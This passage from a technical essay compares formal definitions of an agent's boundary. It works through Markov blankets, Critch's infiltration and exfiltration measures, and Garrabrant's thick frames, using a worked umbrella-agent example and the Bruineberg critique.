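The first two generally stop working when the couplings are stronger, unless they are symmetric, with each variable acting on its neighbour exactly as the neighbour acts on it. Organisms lack this symmetry, since they take in energy and matter and treat the inside and the outside very differently. Aguilera and colleagues therefore conclude that state blankets exist only in a narrow range of systems. They expect nonlinear systems to be no better, though their calculations don't cover these. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines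 the same question in two standard models from nonequilibrium physics, again only for state blankets.

If all four couplings in the formula are 0.1, the remaining correlation between inside and outside is about 0.005. Exact screening-off is rare in these systems, but approximate screening-off is normal when the couplings are weak. The approximation is no longer good at the coupling strengths in Biehl and colleagues' first example.

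### Conditioning on the whole history

In the umbrella example with two readings, the noon reading alone did not screen off the memory from the rain, but both readings together do. Someone who has the full sensor record learns nothing more about the rain by looking at the memory. This is a path blanket, in which the whole trajectories of the inside and the outside are independent given the whole trajectory of the blanket. Da Costa had earlier used state blankets, but in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023) he called the version over trajectories "the proper way" to define a thing's boundary.

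The reason it works is short. In each equation of motion, the noise is whatever remains after subtracting the flow. For the inside, ω_μ = dμ/dt − f_μ(s, a, μ). If the noises on the four kinds of state are independent, the probability of a complete history is a product of four factors, one for each noise. The factors for external and sensory noise involve only η, s and a. Those for active and internal noise involve only s, a and μ. So, with the letters now standing for whole paths,

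P(η, s, a, μ) = G(η, s, a) × K(s, a, μ)

for some functions G and K. Fix the paths of s and a, and what remains is a function of the external path times a function of the internal path, which is just what conditional independence requires. The argument takes the starting states as given. It doesn't need weak couplings or linear equations, and it doesn't need a steady state.

The result requires the noise to be independent. If a sudden change in temperature jolts the inside and the outside at once, their joint probability given the blanket's history no longer factors into an internal and an external term. The result also requires the blanket to be divided into sensory and active states. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa first state it for an undivided blanket that may respond to both sides, which is too general. Suppose one blanket variable responds to the sum of an internal and an external variable.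 Given the blanket variable's history, a higher value of one makes a lower value of the other more likely, so the blanket acts as a collider and makes the inside and outside dependent.

Recent work mostly follows the change but has not settled on one definition. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* explicitly applies its blanket to paths, not steady states, and classifies objects by the statistics of their blankets' paths. It also detects moving blankets, which raise separate problems. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) likewise conditions on blanket paths. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, works one step at a time. An agent and its environment each expose a "port" to the other, and the agent's next state is independent of the environment's current state given the agent's current state and the environment's port. This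 condition resembles the interface in reinforcement learning and allows the two current states to be correlated.

The repair makes the independence claim less informative. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* says that internal and external paths are independent given the blanket if and only if neither side's flow depends directly on the other side. A path blanket therefore comes close to restating how the system is wired, whereas a state blanket was a surprising statistical fact that might or might not follow from the wiring. Once someone has divided a system into an inside, an outside and a suitable layer between them, the independence follows almost automatically, much as every patch of the Game of Life has a boundary-space.

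It is also harder to use, because a single snapshot of the membrane no longer separates a cell from its surroundings. Testing for a blanket therefore takes many records of complete histories. The argument about inference relied on the steady-state distribution, so it also has to be redone. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) does this for paths, with the most likely internal path representing a distribution over external paths.

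### Large systems and weak blankets

Others have tried to defend the state blanket with the sparse coupling conjecture, which says that in sufficiently large, nonlinear systems, if at least one of two variables does not directly influence the other, the two are independent in the steady state given the rest. In symbols, J_uv J_vu = 0 implies H_uv = 0. If the conjecture is right, a system with a path blanket usually also has a state blanket, and the counterexamples above are peculiar to small systems.

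Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, a reply to Aguilera and colleagues, derived the exact condition for linear systems. If internal states have no direct influence on external ones, the two are independent given the blanket exactly when

Σ Q_ηi H_iμ = 0

where i runs over everything except the external states. The sum multiplies two rows of numbers entry by entry, one describing the solenoidal coupling of the external state and the other the statistical dependence of the internal state on everything else. If influences are local, both rows consist mostly of zeros, and in a large system their nonzero entries will rarely coincide. For instance, two rows of ten entries with three nonzero entries each, placed at random, avoid each other 29% of the time. With a thousand entries they do so 99% of the time.

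This makes it plausible that most pairs of internal and external variables are independent given the rest, but a blanket in the strict sense requires independence for *all* such pairs. With a hundred variables inside and a hundred outside, there are 10,000 pairs, and if 99% of them are independent, about a hundred are not. The argument also assumes that most entries of H are zero, and those zeros are the independences in question. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge this and say that whether locality is a fair assumption depends on what real systems are like. For nonlinear systems, they also need to assume that the solenoidal coupling between two variables does not depend on any third.

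Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, accepts that the strict definition of a blanket is too restrictive. Real organisms exchange material with their surroundings, so a perfectly sealed system would be a poor model of one. Sakthivadivel adds up the sums above over all pairs to get a "blanket index". A strict blanket has an index of zero, and a weak blanket has a small one. Under the weakened conjecture, large systems with several timescales have a weak blanket at some timescale, apart from exceptions with probability zero. The index is imperfect because its terms can have opposite signs, so large ones could cancel.

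Supporters reported this as a complete answer. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, wrote that the conjecture was now proved and that essentially all sufficiently large systems have blankets "in the appropriate sense". *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) said that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones. A year later, Da Costa called the same two papers "partial demonstrations", which seems more accurate, since they support a weaker conclusion than the original conjecture, under assumptions about locality and timescales.

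Weakening the blanket condition has drawbacks too. Sakthivadivel requires independence only for the variables one wants to measure, on the timescale one cares about. Someone has to choose these and decide how small an index is small enough. Once blankets are this common, we also learn little about a system from knowing that it has one. Whether such a boundary is still something found in the world is a separate dispute.

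### Putting a boundary to the test

The best argument for Markov blankets is that data can show that a proposed blanket is wrong. All 256 ways of filling in the small umbrella table were Cartesian frames, and no observation could have counted against any of them. We can also test a blanket without first deciding what the system's options are. This makes blankets suitable for bacteria and chemical patterns, where any list of choices would be invented.

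Blankets, unlike frames, also come in degrees. Suppose that one time in ten the memory copies the rain directly instead of the sensor, perhaps because the agent smells the rain. The memory and the rain then share about 0.34 bits of information, but only 0.004 bits once we know the sensor's reading. The sensor is still a very good blanket, and the remaining 0.004 bits measure how far it is from a perfect one.

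Pearson (2026) carried out such a test in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, using a system that seems well suited to it. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that diffuse and react on a surface. At some settings they form spots that grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die. Pearson simulated the model on a grid of about a million points and recorded 96,315 observations of individual spots. The inside was the average concentration in a spot's core, and the outside was the average in a ring around it. The proposed blanket was the flux, the net flow of each chemical across the spot's edge.

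The two sides shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Conditioning on the flux should have reduced this to zero, but raised it to 0.130. The flux depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides, so it is a collider, an effect of both, like the agent's getting wet. Given the difference, knowing one side's concentration tells you the other's. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge itself removed only about a fifth of the dependence.

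Pearson then widened the boundary to a band of the surrounding surface and measured the dependence between the spot's core and what lay beyond the band. As a control, Pearson ran the same test on disks of equal size placed where there were no spots. The spots had a radius of about 21 pixels.

| Width of band in pixels | None (flux only) | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots, in nats | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
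| Dependence for empty disks, in nats | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The negative values are estimation noise. A spot has a blanket, at least approximately, but the blanket is about as thick as the spot's radius.

The evidence that the thin boundary fails is stronger than the evidence that the thick one succeeds. If averages over two regions remain dependent, the full states of those regions must be at least as dependent, but independent averages could hide a dependence in the details. Pearson also tested states at a single instant, so the result does not rule out path blankets. The simulated chemistry has no noise, which is a separate problem for any definition based on probability.

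The control matters most for anyone hoping to find agents this way, because the empty disks also have blankets, and theirs are thinner. Diffusion produces screening-off at a distance everywhere on the surface, with or without a spot. Pearson attributes only the extra eight pixels of thickness to the spots.

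## Definitions that combine factorization and screening-off

Cartesian frames describe an agent's choices, but they can't represent a small leak between the agent and its environment. Markov blankets can, though they don't include choices. In 2022, Critch and Garrabrant each proposed a definition that factors the state of the world and then adds a screening-off condition. Critch's definition measures leaks in bits and distinguishes their direction, while Garrabrant's doesn't use probabilities.

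### Critch's directed Markov blanket

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) defines living systems rather than agents, because many living systems aren't very agentic. A living system has an interior and a boundary that approximately separates the interior from the rest of the world. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward. The interior and the boundary together make decisions that maintain this structure.

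Critch treats the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each state W is a complete description of the world. The probabilities for the first state and for moving from one state to another determine a probability distribution over possible histories, which Critch calls ϕ.

Each state then splits into four parts: the interior V (which Critch calls the viscera), the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. The states are in one-to-one correspondence with the combinations of these parts, so this is a factorization in the strict sense. The parts don't have to be regions of space. In the umbrella example, V is the memory, A the decision, P the sensor and E the rain.

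The boundary does its job if certain direct influences from one moment to the next are nearly absent:

| Parts at time t+1 | May depend on, at time t | Should hardly depend on, at time t |
|---|---|---|
| V and A | V, A, P | E |
| P and E | A, P, E | V |

These are the same missing links as in Friston's equations of motion, with P as the sensory states. *Causal blankets*, a 2020 paper by Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, had already given those equations in discrete time. Critch divides the boundary slightly differently, by which side mainly controls each part, whereas *A free energy principle for a particular physics* sorts blanket states by whether external states act on them at all.

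The larger difference is that Critch doesn't require the inside and the outside to be independent at any single moment. Rosas and colleagues, crediting Nathaniel Virgo, object that a state blanket rules out memories that an agent keeps after every trace of them has gone from its senses and actions. Critch's condition takes the present interior as given and restricts only what can newly enter it. The umbrella agent had no state blanket because it remembered a morning reading that its sensor had since lost, but it satisfies Critch's condition exactly.

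### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch measures departures from the ideal with two quantities:

- Infil(ϕ) = Agg_t I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)
- Exfil(ϕ) = Agg_t I(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1} ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t)

I(X ; Y | Z) is the mutual information between X and Y once Z is known, and Agg combines the values for all time steps, for instance as an average or maximum. Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next interior and action beyond what the system's present state provides. Exfiltration is the same measure with the system and environment swapped. It would be above zero if, before the agent did anything, a passer-by could tell what it remembered.

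To work out an example, suppose it rains all day or not at all, and consider the step in which the umbrella agent forms its memory. The sensor already shows a reading, while the memory and the decision are still blank. Nine times in ten the memory copies the sensor, with the usual 10% error. One time in ten it registers the rain directly and correctly. When the sensor reads rain, the memory will therefore read rain with probability 0.91 if it is raining and 0.81 if it is dry. Someone who knows only the sensor's reading has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the memory. Learning the weather as well reduces this to 0.463 bits. The difference, about 0.006 bits, bypasses the sensor. (The similar leak in the previous section came to 0.004 bits because the direct reading was also wrong 10% of the time.)

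If this is the only leaky step in a day of ten steps, the maximum is 0.006 bits and the average is 0.0006 bits. The length of a step matters even more. If one step is long enough for the rain to affect the sensor and the sensor to affect the memory, all the information the memory gains in that step counts as infiltration. That would be 0.32 bits for the original agent, even though it has no leak. Critch mentions adding a parameter for step length but doesn't consider it crucial.

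Reading these numbers as amounts of information that have crossed the boundary is also risky. Suppose a broken sensor reads rain or dry at random, and the memory records whether the reading matches the weather. The memory is then independent of the weather, but the weather and the reading together determine it, so infiltration is a full bit. *Information Flows?* (2015) gives a similar example for transfer entropy, a closely related measure of how much one time series helps to predict another. In both cases the source does influence the recipient, but the number of bits isn't the amount of information the recipient contains about the source.

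### The decision rule

A decision rule, in Critch's sense, is a function r that takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. It ignores the environment, although the true probabilities may depend on it. Critch considers several ways to measure the resulting error. One is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise, in bits, for someone who predicts the system with r instead of the true probabilities. By a standard identity, this error at each step has two parts:

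error of r = I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t) + D

D is the average divergence between r and the best prediction from V, A and P alone. It is never negative, and it is zero for the best rule. Infiltration is therefore the error that no decision rule can remove, so a rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero.

For the leaky umbrella agent, the best rule is that the memory matches the sensor with probability 0.9, which is also the rule for an agent with no leak. Someone who recorded only the sensor and the memory could therefore never detect the leak.

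A rule can describe a system well without being a good rule for it to follow. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* compares two controllers that respond to random challenges through a noisy sensor, memory and actuator. One takes the action its memory indicates, and the other takes the opposite action. Every channel carries the same amount of information in both, but the first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%. Similarly, low infiltration can't show that a boundary benefits the system inside it.

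Critch deals with this by requiring the arrangement to perpetuate itself, so the system's decisions must not destroy the conditions that make its decision rule accurate. A matching "situation rule" for the other side predicts the next P and E from the present A, P and E. It works only if exfiltration is low and the environment stays hospitable enough, and Critch suggests that this could define a system's niche. The decision rule also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA, material crosses both boundaries, but neither cell violates the other's if each opens by its own decision rule.

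Critch says the whole construction is much like a Cartesian frame extended through time. We can make this comparison exact when neither rule involves chance. Given a starting state, any decision rule paired with any situation rule then produces exactly one history. With decision rules as rows and situation rules as columns, these pairings form a Cartesian frame over histories. Although the states factor one-to-one, this frame isn't a strict factorization of the histories, because two decision rules that differ only in circumstances that never arise produce the same history.

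After drafting the definition, Critch found that a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston contained a nearly identical diagram. Critch mainly disagrees with the textbook's assumption that living systems minimize free energy. He objects that many organisms settle for what is good enough, that groups of organisms can bargain to save energy for other goals, and that organisms probably persist because they keep functioning as decision-makers, not because they minimize surprise. The objection about saving energy seems mistaken, since variational free energy measures surprise, not fuel. The last objection identifies a real difference, because a system that is constantly surprised can still satisfy Critch's definition if its decision rule remains accurate.

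### Garrabrant's thick frames

The factorizations in the section on Cartesian frames were thin, meaning that everything belonged either to the agent or to the environment. *Boundaries vs Frames* adds thick factorizations, in which the inside and the outside overlap and the overlap is the boundary. For example, a region of the plane and its outside can both include the edge between them, which is then the boundary.

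To turn this picture into a statement about states, let a state of the world assign a number to every point of the plane, varying continuously from place to place as temperature does. A state of the inside is then a continuous function on the inner region, and a state of the outside is a continuous function on the outer one. The states of the world are not simply all pairs of these, because two functions that disagree on the edge can't belong to the same world. But once we fix a function f on the edge, every inside state that matches f can occur with every outside state that matches f:

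S = Σ_f Inside_f × Outside_f

S is the set of states of the world, Inside_f and Outside_f are the sets of inside and outside states that agree with f, and the sum runs over every possible f. In the thin case there is no edge, so there is only one f and the formula reduces to an ordinary product.

A row of three cells works the same way. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 3, and neighbours may differ by at most 1. The inside is the left and middle cells, and the outside is the middle and right cells. Each side has 10 possible states, but only 26 of the 100 pairs are possible worlds. A 0 on the left rules out a 3 on the right. Once we know the middle cell, knowing the left cell rules out no further values of the right one. Middle values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 2 × 2, 3 × 3, 3 × 3 and 2 × 2 worlds, for a total of 26.

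As with thin factorizations, this independence depends only on what is possible. Even if the left and right cells were equal in 99% of cases, the middle cell could still count as a thick boundary, although it wouldn't be a Markov blanket. Thick frames therefore suit rigid constraints but are of little use for noisy ones. All sixteen worlds in the umbrella example are possible, so the memory and the rain are already independent in this sense without any boundary, and the leak makes no difference. Garrabrant has a stricter condition in mind, the conditional orthogonality of finite factored sets, a later theory than Cartesian frames, but the essay applies it only loosely.

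*Boundaries vs Frames* also suggests that the history of an agent's development might be part of its boundary, since it helps screen off the agent from its environment. This resembles the move from state blankets to path blankets. The essay connects privacy with keeping information inside the boundary (low exfiltration, in Critch's terms) and free will with keeping outside control out (low infiltration).

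### What Critch and Garrabrant disagree about

Garrabrant wrote *Boundaries vs Frames* in response to an early draft of Critch's post, before the active/passive distinction had become central. Garrabrant later commented on the published post, still working from an old draft, and admitted having treated screening-off as symmetric. Critch's arrows showed that this was an important mistake. Finite factored sets could not express which way information flows.

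The two definitions still assign the boundary differently. In a thick frame, the boundary is part of both the agent and the environment. Critch makes it a separate factor and counts it as part of the living system. This difference matters less because Critch's decision rule updates only V and A, while the situation rule updates the passive boundary along with the environment.

The split into active and passive parts is more contentious. Garrabrant expects that some features of a boundary are controlled by both sides or by neither, and proposes letting the two parts overlap. The active part would be the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing out of the interior, and the passive part would be the smallest that contains all the information flowing in. Critch replies that one could assign each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value,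 a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant grants that this would produce a clean split but doubts that the resulting categories would be natural.

Rosas and colleagues had already built something close to Garrabrant's proposal. Their method takes two interacting processes, X and Y. The active variable is the coarsest summary of X's past that preserves everything X's past adds to predictions of Y's next state, and the sensory variable is the corresponding summary of Y's past. They prove that every pair of processes has exactly one such "causal blanket", apart from relabelling. The method doesn't require anyone to sort features by hand, but because every pair has a blanket, having one doesn't distinguish an agent from any other half of a world divided in two.

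Causal blankets also leave out any dependence that arises within a single step. Rosas and colleagues measure this dependence separately and consider systems with a lot of it poorly suited to a description in terms of perception and action. Infiltration and exfiltration leave it out too. If a single coin toss at each step set both the interior and the environment, both measures would be zero even though inside and outside always matched. Critch's causal diagram excludes this case, so checking for a boundary also requires testing for it.

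Garrabrant's remaining objections are to Critch's building blocks. Garrabrant would prefer features of the world to a fixed set of nodes, and would rather not place agents in a pre-existing linear time, since time may be mostly a matter of screening-off. No one has yet worked out an alternative that keeps the direction of the arrows.

Critch and Garrabrant agreed more easily on terminology. Garrabrant accepted Critch's terms "partition" and "factorization" and agreed to use "boundary" for both constructions. He declined to rename Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations" because he saw little benefit in the change.

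### Should interventions define the boundary?

Infiltration depends on ϕ, the distribution over histories, so the same leak can look large or small depending on what usually happens. The agent in each of these cases is the one whose memory registers the rain directly one time in ten:

| Circumstances | Infiltration in bits |
|---|---|
| Rain on half of all days, sensor wrong 10% of the time | 0.006 |
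| Rain on one day in 100, sensor wrong 10% of the time | 0.0005 |
| Rain on half of all days, sensor never wrong | 0 |

With a perfect sensor, infiltration would be zero even if the memory always registered the rain directly and never used the sensor, because anyone who knows the reading already knows the weather. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) describe the general problem in *Quantifying causal influences*. If one cause of an effect is a copy of another, conditional mutual information can be zero no matter how strongly the copy acts on the effect.

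The dependence on ϕ also makes it harder to find unknown boundaries. In records of a lone glider crossing an empty Game of Life grid, so little happens that many ways of dividing the grid will show almost no infiltration. Records in which the glider meets other patterns would rule out most of these divisions, but someone has to decide which encounters to include.

One remedy is to define the boundary by what happens when an experimenter sets variables directly. If we hold the sensor at one reading and decide the weather by tossing a coin, the memory and the weather share about 0.015 bits in all three cases. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a cause's actual influence, given how often it takes each value, from its potential influence, which is the most information it could transmit under any choice of inputs. They prefer actual influence for measuring causal strength because rare inputs are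 hard to study and may not matter much. The preference seems less obvious for boundaries, because actual influence can be low even when the boundary would not block it, simply because the cause rarely varies.

The objection is weaker against Critch's exact definition than against its use in practice. Critch's four parts include everything in the world, so no hidden common cause can produce infiltration. If infiltration is above zero, the environment affects the system within that step. If ϕ also gives every state nonzero probability at every step, zero infiltration means the environment has no such effect. The choice of ϕ then changes the size of a leak but not whether there is one. But the size matters for a definition that allows approximate boundaries, and in practice no record contains every variable or every state.

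Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, show that observation alone can mislead a learner trying to work out which of its observations its own actions affect. When a hidden cause drives both the actions and an irrelevant observation, that observation can share more information with the actions than one the learner controls. They therefore record 80 runs with ordinary actions and 80 with random ones, and keep the observations whose typical movements differ between the two sets. On the hardest version of a simulated running task, a learner using these observations scored 436, compared with 33 for observations chosen by mutual information and 472 for the correct set. The method covers only the outgoing half of a boundary, and it requires knowing which variables are the actions and being able to override them.

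*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) describes a program that tries to find whole agents from observation alone. The program groups variables that share information, then keeps the groups whose boundaries leak less than a set amount. In simulations of simple controllers, it quickly merged agents that interacted. It also classified separate solar panels as one agent because they responded to the sun in the same way. Shading one panel would presumably separate them. Zarncke notes that interventions like this could reveal the causal structure, but the program doesn't use interventions.

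*Discovering Agents* assumes that a procedure for measuring and setting every variable already exists. Interventions such as setting the weather while holding a sensor fixed are easy in a simulation but hard in most living systems. The paper's test also looks for adaptation rather than separation. A mouse on a three-square grid counts as an agent because it would go the other way if the cheese were usually on the other side and it had time to learn this. The test identifies which of the listed variables is the mouse's decision, but not where the mouse ends.

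Interventions don't remove the modeller's choices either. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* measures influence in both directions by flipping single cells at random in one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. The results depend on the experimenter's choice of boundary and time horizon, as well as on which cells are flipped and which states the system can reach. For one pair of rules, widening the inner region from 6 cells to 20 changed the balance of influence from mostly inward to slightly outward. The added cells also switched to the inner region's rule, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the boundary.

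## Whether the boundary is found in the world or chosen by the modeller

Anyone who writes down a Cartesian frame openly chooses the boundary. Six strict factorizations fit the four umbrella worlds, and nothing in the theory favours one over the others. Researchers who use Markov blankets more often present the boundary as a property of the system that they can find mathematically. If this difference is real, blankets have a large advantage, because they could settle arguments about where an organism or a mind ends.

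### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the mathematics can't settle such arguments on its own. They think the term "Markov blanket" now covers two different things. A Pearl blanket is part of a statistical model, and someone making an inference can use it to identify which variables they can ignore. A preprint of the paper gives an example with 18 hidden variables, where estimating one requires considering only six of the other 17. A Friston blanket is a physical border, such as a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues compare Pearl blankets to contour lines, which are only on the map, and Friston blankets to rivers, which are also in the landscape.

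They trace the change to a simulation in Friston's 2013 paper "Life as we know it". Particles move through a viscous fluid and act on each other through short-range Newtonian and electrochemical forces. At the end of the run, Friston records which particles affect which others electrochemically and treats the record as a graph. He labels the eight most densely connected particles "internal", uses Pearl's method to find their blanket, and counts everything else as external. In a picture of the fluid, the blanket forms a ring around the internal particles, much like a membrane.

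The ring depends on several of Friston's decisions, even though it looks like a discovery. He chose to have eight internal particles, counted electrochemical influences but not Newtonian ones, and assumed that the fluid had reached a steady state when the simulation stopped. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a different graph. The ring shape is also unsurprising, because with short-range forces a particle's neighbours in the graph are usually its neighbours in space. Bruineberg and colleagues accept this as a toy model but object to the further conclusion that the fluid itself, or a living cell, has a blanket.

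That conclusion needs an extra premise. A literalist would say the world is a network of the kind the mathematics describes. A realist would say blankets represent real boundaries without being identical to them. An instrumentalist would say only that modelling the world this way is useful. Bruineberg and colleagues think literalists and realists need a metaphysical argument that no theorem supplies, and they call instrumentalism "less problematic but also less interesting".

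### How the blanket moves with the description

Their most damaging argument is that conditional independence depends on which variables a model contains. In the knee-jerk reflex, a doctor's hammer makes the patient's spinal neurons fire. A command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire. Suppose we treat the command and the intention behind it as internal states. The Markov blanket around these states has to include the neurons, because the command acts on them, and the hammer, because the neurons' firing is a collider, an effect of both the hammer and the command. By Friston's rule, the hammer is then one of the patient's sensory states.

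Adding detail to the model changes what is in the blanket. The model could be called too crude, because the hammer acts on a tendon. If we add the tendon's stretch sensor, it replaces the hammer in the blanket, which is a much more sensible result. But if we also add the chemicals at the synapse between the sensor and the spinal neurons, they replace the sensor. Bruineberg and colleagues cite Michael Anderson's observation that there is always some cause still closer to the brain.

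These blankets are all valid, since the hammer, the stretch sensor and the synapse would each, together with the neurons, screen off the patient's intention from the doctor's. An experiment could check each of these independences, but we couldn't use it to decide which variable to call the patient's boundary. Pearl's recipe picks the closest variable that the modeller happened to include.

Bruineberg and colleagues add that researchers also use causal networks to plan interventions, and that these networks show how the parts of a system influence each other. This makes the arrows less dependent on the modeller's convenience. But it gives no reason to prefer one of the three blankets over the others, because the hammer, sensor and synapse are all real links in the causal chain.

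### The replies

The paper drew 35 commentaries. *The Emperor Is Naked* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) organizes its response to them around three questions, the first being whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets. One commentator argued that the differences lie in the models and not in the type of blanket, and considered when a blanket can be interpreted as a surface in space. This argument seems right about the mathematics, but it does not answer the main objection, because whether a blanket is a physical border then depends on something other than the conditional independence that defines it.

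Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to treat a modelling tool as a physical thing, but they see a continuum between the two readings. Pearson's chemical spots fit this view well. Pearson chose to measure average concentrations and test bands of certain widths, but the simulated chemistry determined the width at which the dependence disappeared.

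*Nothing but a useful tool* defends the instrumental reading, arguing that instrumentalism is more interesting and more contentious than Bruineberg and colleagues suggest. Another commentator thought an instrumentalist version of the Friston-blanket project would be interesting but isn't viable. The instrumental reading is enough for some purposes. An engineer deciding which signals to monitor, for example, only needs the independence to hold in the data. But the reading can't support the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's claim, which Bruineberg and colleagues quote, that an agent disappears when its blanket breaks down, because a model can stop applying to something that still exists.

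A different reply is that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to yield a single boundary. The commentator who made it added that the auxiliary assumptions needn't be arbitrary and give no reason to be an instrumentalist. The philosopher Andy Clark had already written in 2017 that there are often several such boundaries at once. This reply is the best of them, because a thing can have several real boundaries, just as a city has both a municipal limit and a built-up edge. But accepting it means giving up one of the main attractions of blankets. Some authors hoped to use them to decide whether a mind can extend beyond the body, for instance into a notebook. Blankets can't decide that if one surrounds the brain and another surrounds the brain and notebook together.

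*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) treats the agent itself as the relevant modeller. On this view, a thinking system needs a causal model of its own boundary as well as of the world to work out the consequences of its actions, so the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder". That could be a good account of how people tell their own actions from other events, but it can't help us find agents, because we would first need to find the agent doing the modelling.

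### Too many blankets

The umbrella example shows how much the data decide. There are 50 ways to sort the rain, sensor, memory and decision into an inside, a blanket and an outside, if neither the inside nor the outside may be empty. In 40 of them the inside and outside are still dependent given the blanket. The remaining ten consist of these five divisions, each of which works with either side as the inside:

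| One side | Blanket | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Sensor | Memory, decision |
| Rain | Sensor, decision | Memory |
| Rain | Sensor, memory | Decision |
| Rain, sensor | Memory | Decision |
| Sensor | Rain, memory | Decision |

The statistics rule out four-fifths of the candidates, but they don't distinguish an agent that senses the weather from a "rain agent" that acts on the sensor. Requiring the smallest blanket leaves the first and fourth rows, in which the boundary is either the sensor or the memory.

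Bruineberg and colleagues make the same point about larger networks: Pearl's recipe finds a blanket only after someone has decided which variables are inside. They also notice an inconsistency in a 2019 paper by Ramstead and colleagues, who first describe their method as "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries" but later write of "placing" a blanket around *Homo sapiens*, with smaller blankets inside it and larger ones beyond. If there are blankets at every scale, a further principle is needed to pick out the interesting ones.

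Stationarity is both too lenient and too strict as a test of whether a boundary is real. Friston's later work requires a steady state, which would exclude a puff of smoke on the grounds that a real thing's boundary lasts. But if a whole system is in a steady state, so is every part of it, because fixed probabilities for all the variables imply fixed probabilities for any selection of them. Half a cell therefore passes whenever the cell does. Any patch of a gas in thermal equilibrium also passes, though a theory of agents shouldn't apply to it, as a reader of *Boundaries vs Frames* remarks. The test also excludes anything that grows, divides or dies. Critch's requirement that a living system's own decisions maintain its boundary is more promising, although someone still has to specify how long the boundary must last.

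Simplicity, the other main candidate, can help choose a model but not one of the ten divisions, because they all divide the same model and so have the same score. Statisticians often prefer the model that explains the data with the fewest assumptions. In the umbrella example, this favours the chain from rain to decision, which takes seven numbers to specify. An arbitrary distribution over the four variables takes 15, and adding an arrow from the rain to the memory would raise the chain's seven to nine without improving the fit.

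We could instead ask which division gives the simplest useful description. If we want to predict only whether the umbrella leaves the house, we should draw the line at the memory and ignore everything before it, but if we want to know how the agent responds to weather, we should draw it at the sensor. Simplicity gives a definite answer here only once we have chosen what to predict. The answer also depends on the instruments. As Bruineberg and colleagues point out, a brain scan that averages over many neurons can't support a model of individual ones.

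### What could select a frame

A frame contains no probabilities, but we can use probabilities from outside it to choose among frames. If we again ignore the sensor and the memory, we can factor the four worlds in three ways: weather and umbrella, weather and match, or umbrella and match, where "match" means that the agent has the umbrella if and only if it rains. A natural rule is to choose two statistically independent factors.

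The agent's umbrella matches the weather on 75.6% of both wet and dry days, so the weather and the match are independent, while the weather and the umbrella aren't. This is sensible for an agent that follows a fallible sensor, because it makes the weather one factor and how well the agent tracks it the other. But because it rains on exactly half of all days, the umbrella and the match are independent too. If it rained on 30% of days, only the weather and the match would be independent. Even then, the rule wouldn't determine which of them belongs to the agent, and if the sensor made more mistakes in dry weather than in wet, usually no pair would be independent.

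In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant describes his work on finite factored sets as largely a search for "the one true underlying factorization" and says he no longer expects things to be that simple. He wants to be able to reason with several frames at once, even if no deeper factorization underlies them all.

The umbrella worlds show how that can happen. Suppose we want to use both "weather and umbrella" and "weather and match". A deeper factorization would have to split the factors of both into smaller pieces, but four worlds can be factored only as two times two, and a factor of two can't be split. Treating the weather, the umbrella and the match as three factors would give eight combinations, half of them contradictory, such as an umbrella in the rain that fails to match. Adding detail to the worlds doesn't help, because the weather and the umbrella together always determine the match.

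Abel and colleagues reach a similar view from reinforcement learning. They argue that we can say whether a system is an agent only relative to a "reference frame", which is a set of commitments and not a Cartesian frame. One of these commitments is a boundary, and they mention a Markov blanket as one way to specify it. On their account, a modeller who uses a blanket is therefore still choosing the boundary. They claim that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries.

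Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work. Examples like Bohr's stick support the claim that several boundaries are plausible, but not the stronger claim that the choice among them is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues also consider the objection that moving the boundary picks out a different agent, but set it aside because their case about agency doesn't rest on boundaries alone. The objection is still serious for the boundary itself. If a person and a person with a stick are two agents, each could have a definite boundary, and the only choice would be which agent to talk about.

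Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a boundary, but they suggest choosing by predictive or explanatory power, following Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful. Garrabrant likewise expects some frames to be more predictive than others. This would make frames less arbitrary than they first appear, because once the modeller has chosen what to predict, which frame predicts it best is a matter of fact. The search for the right blanket led to the same conclusion.

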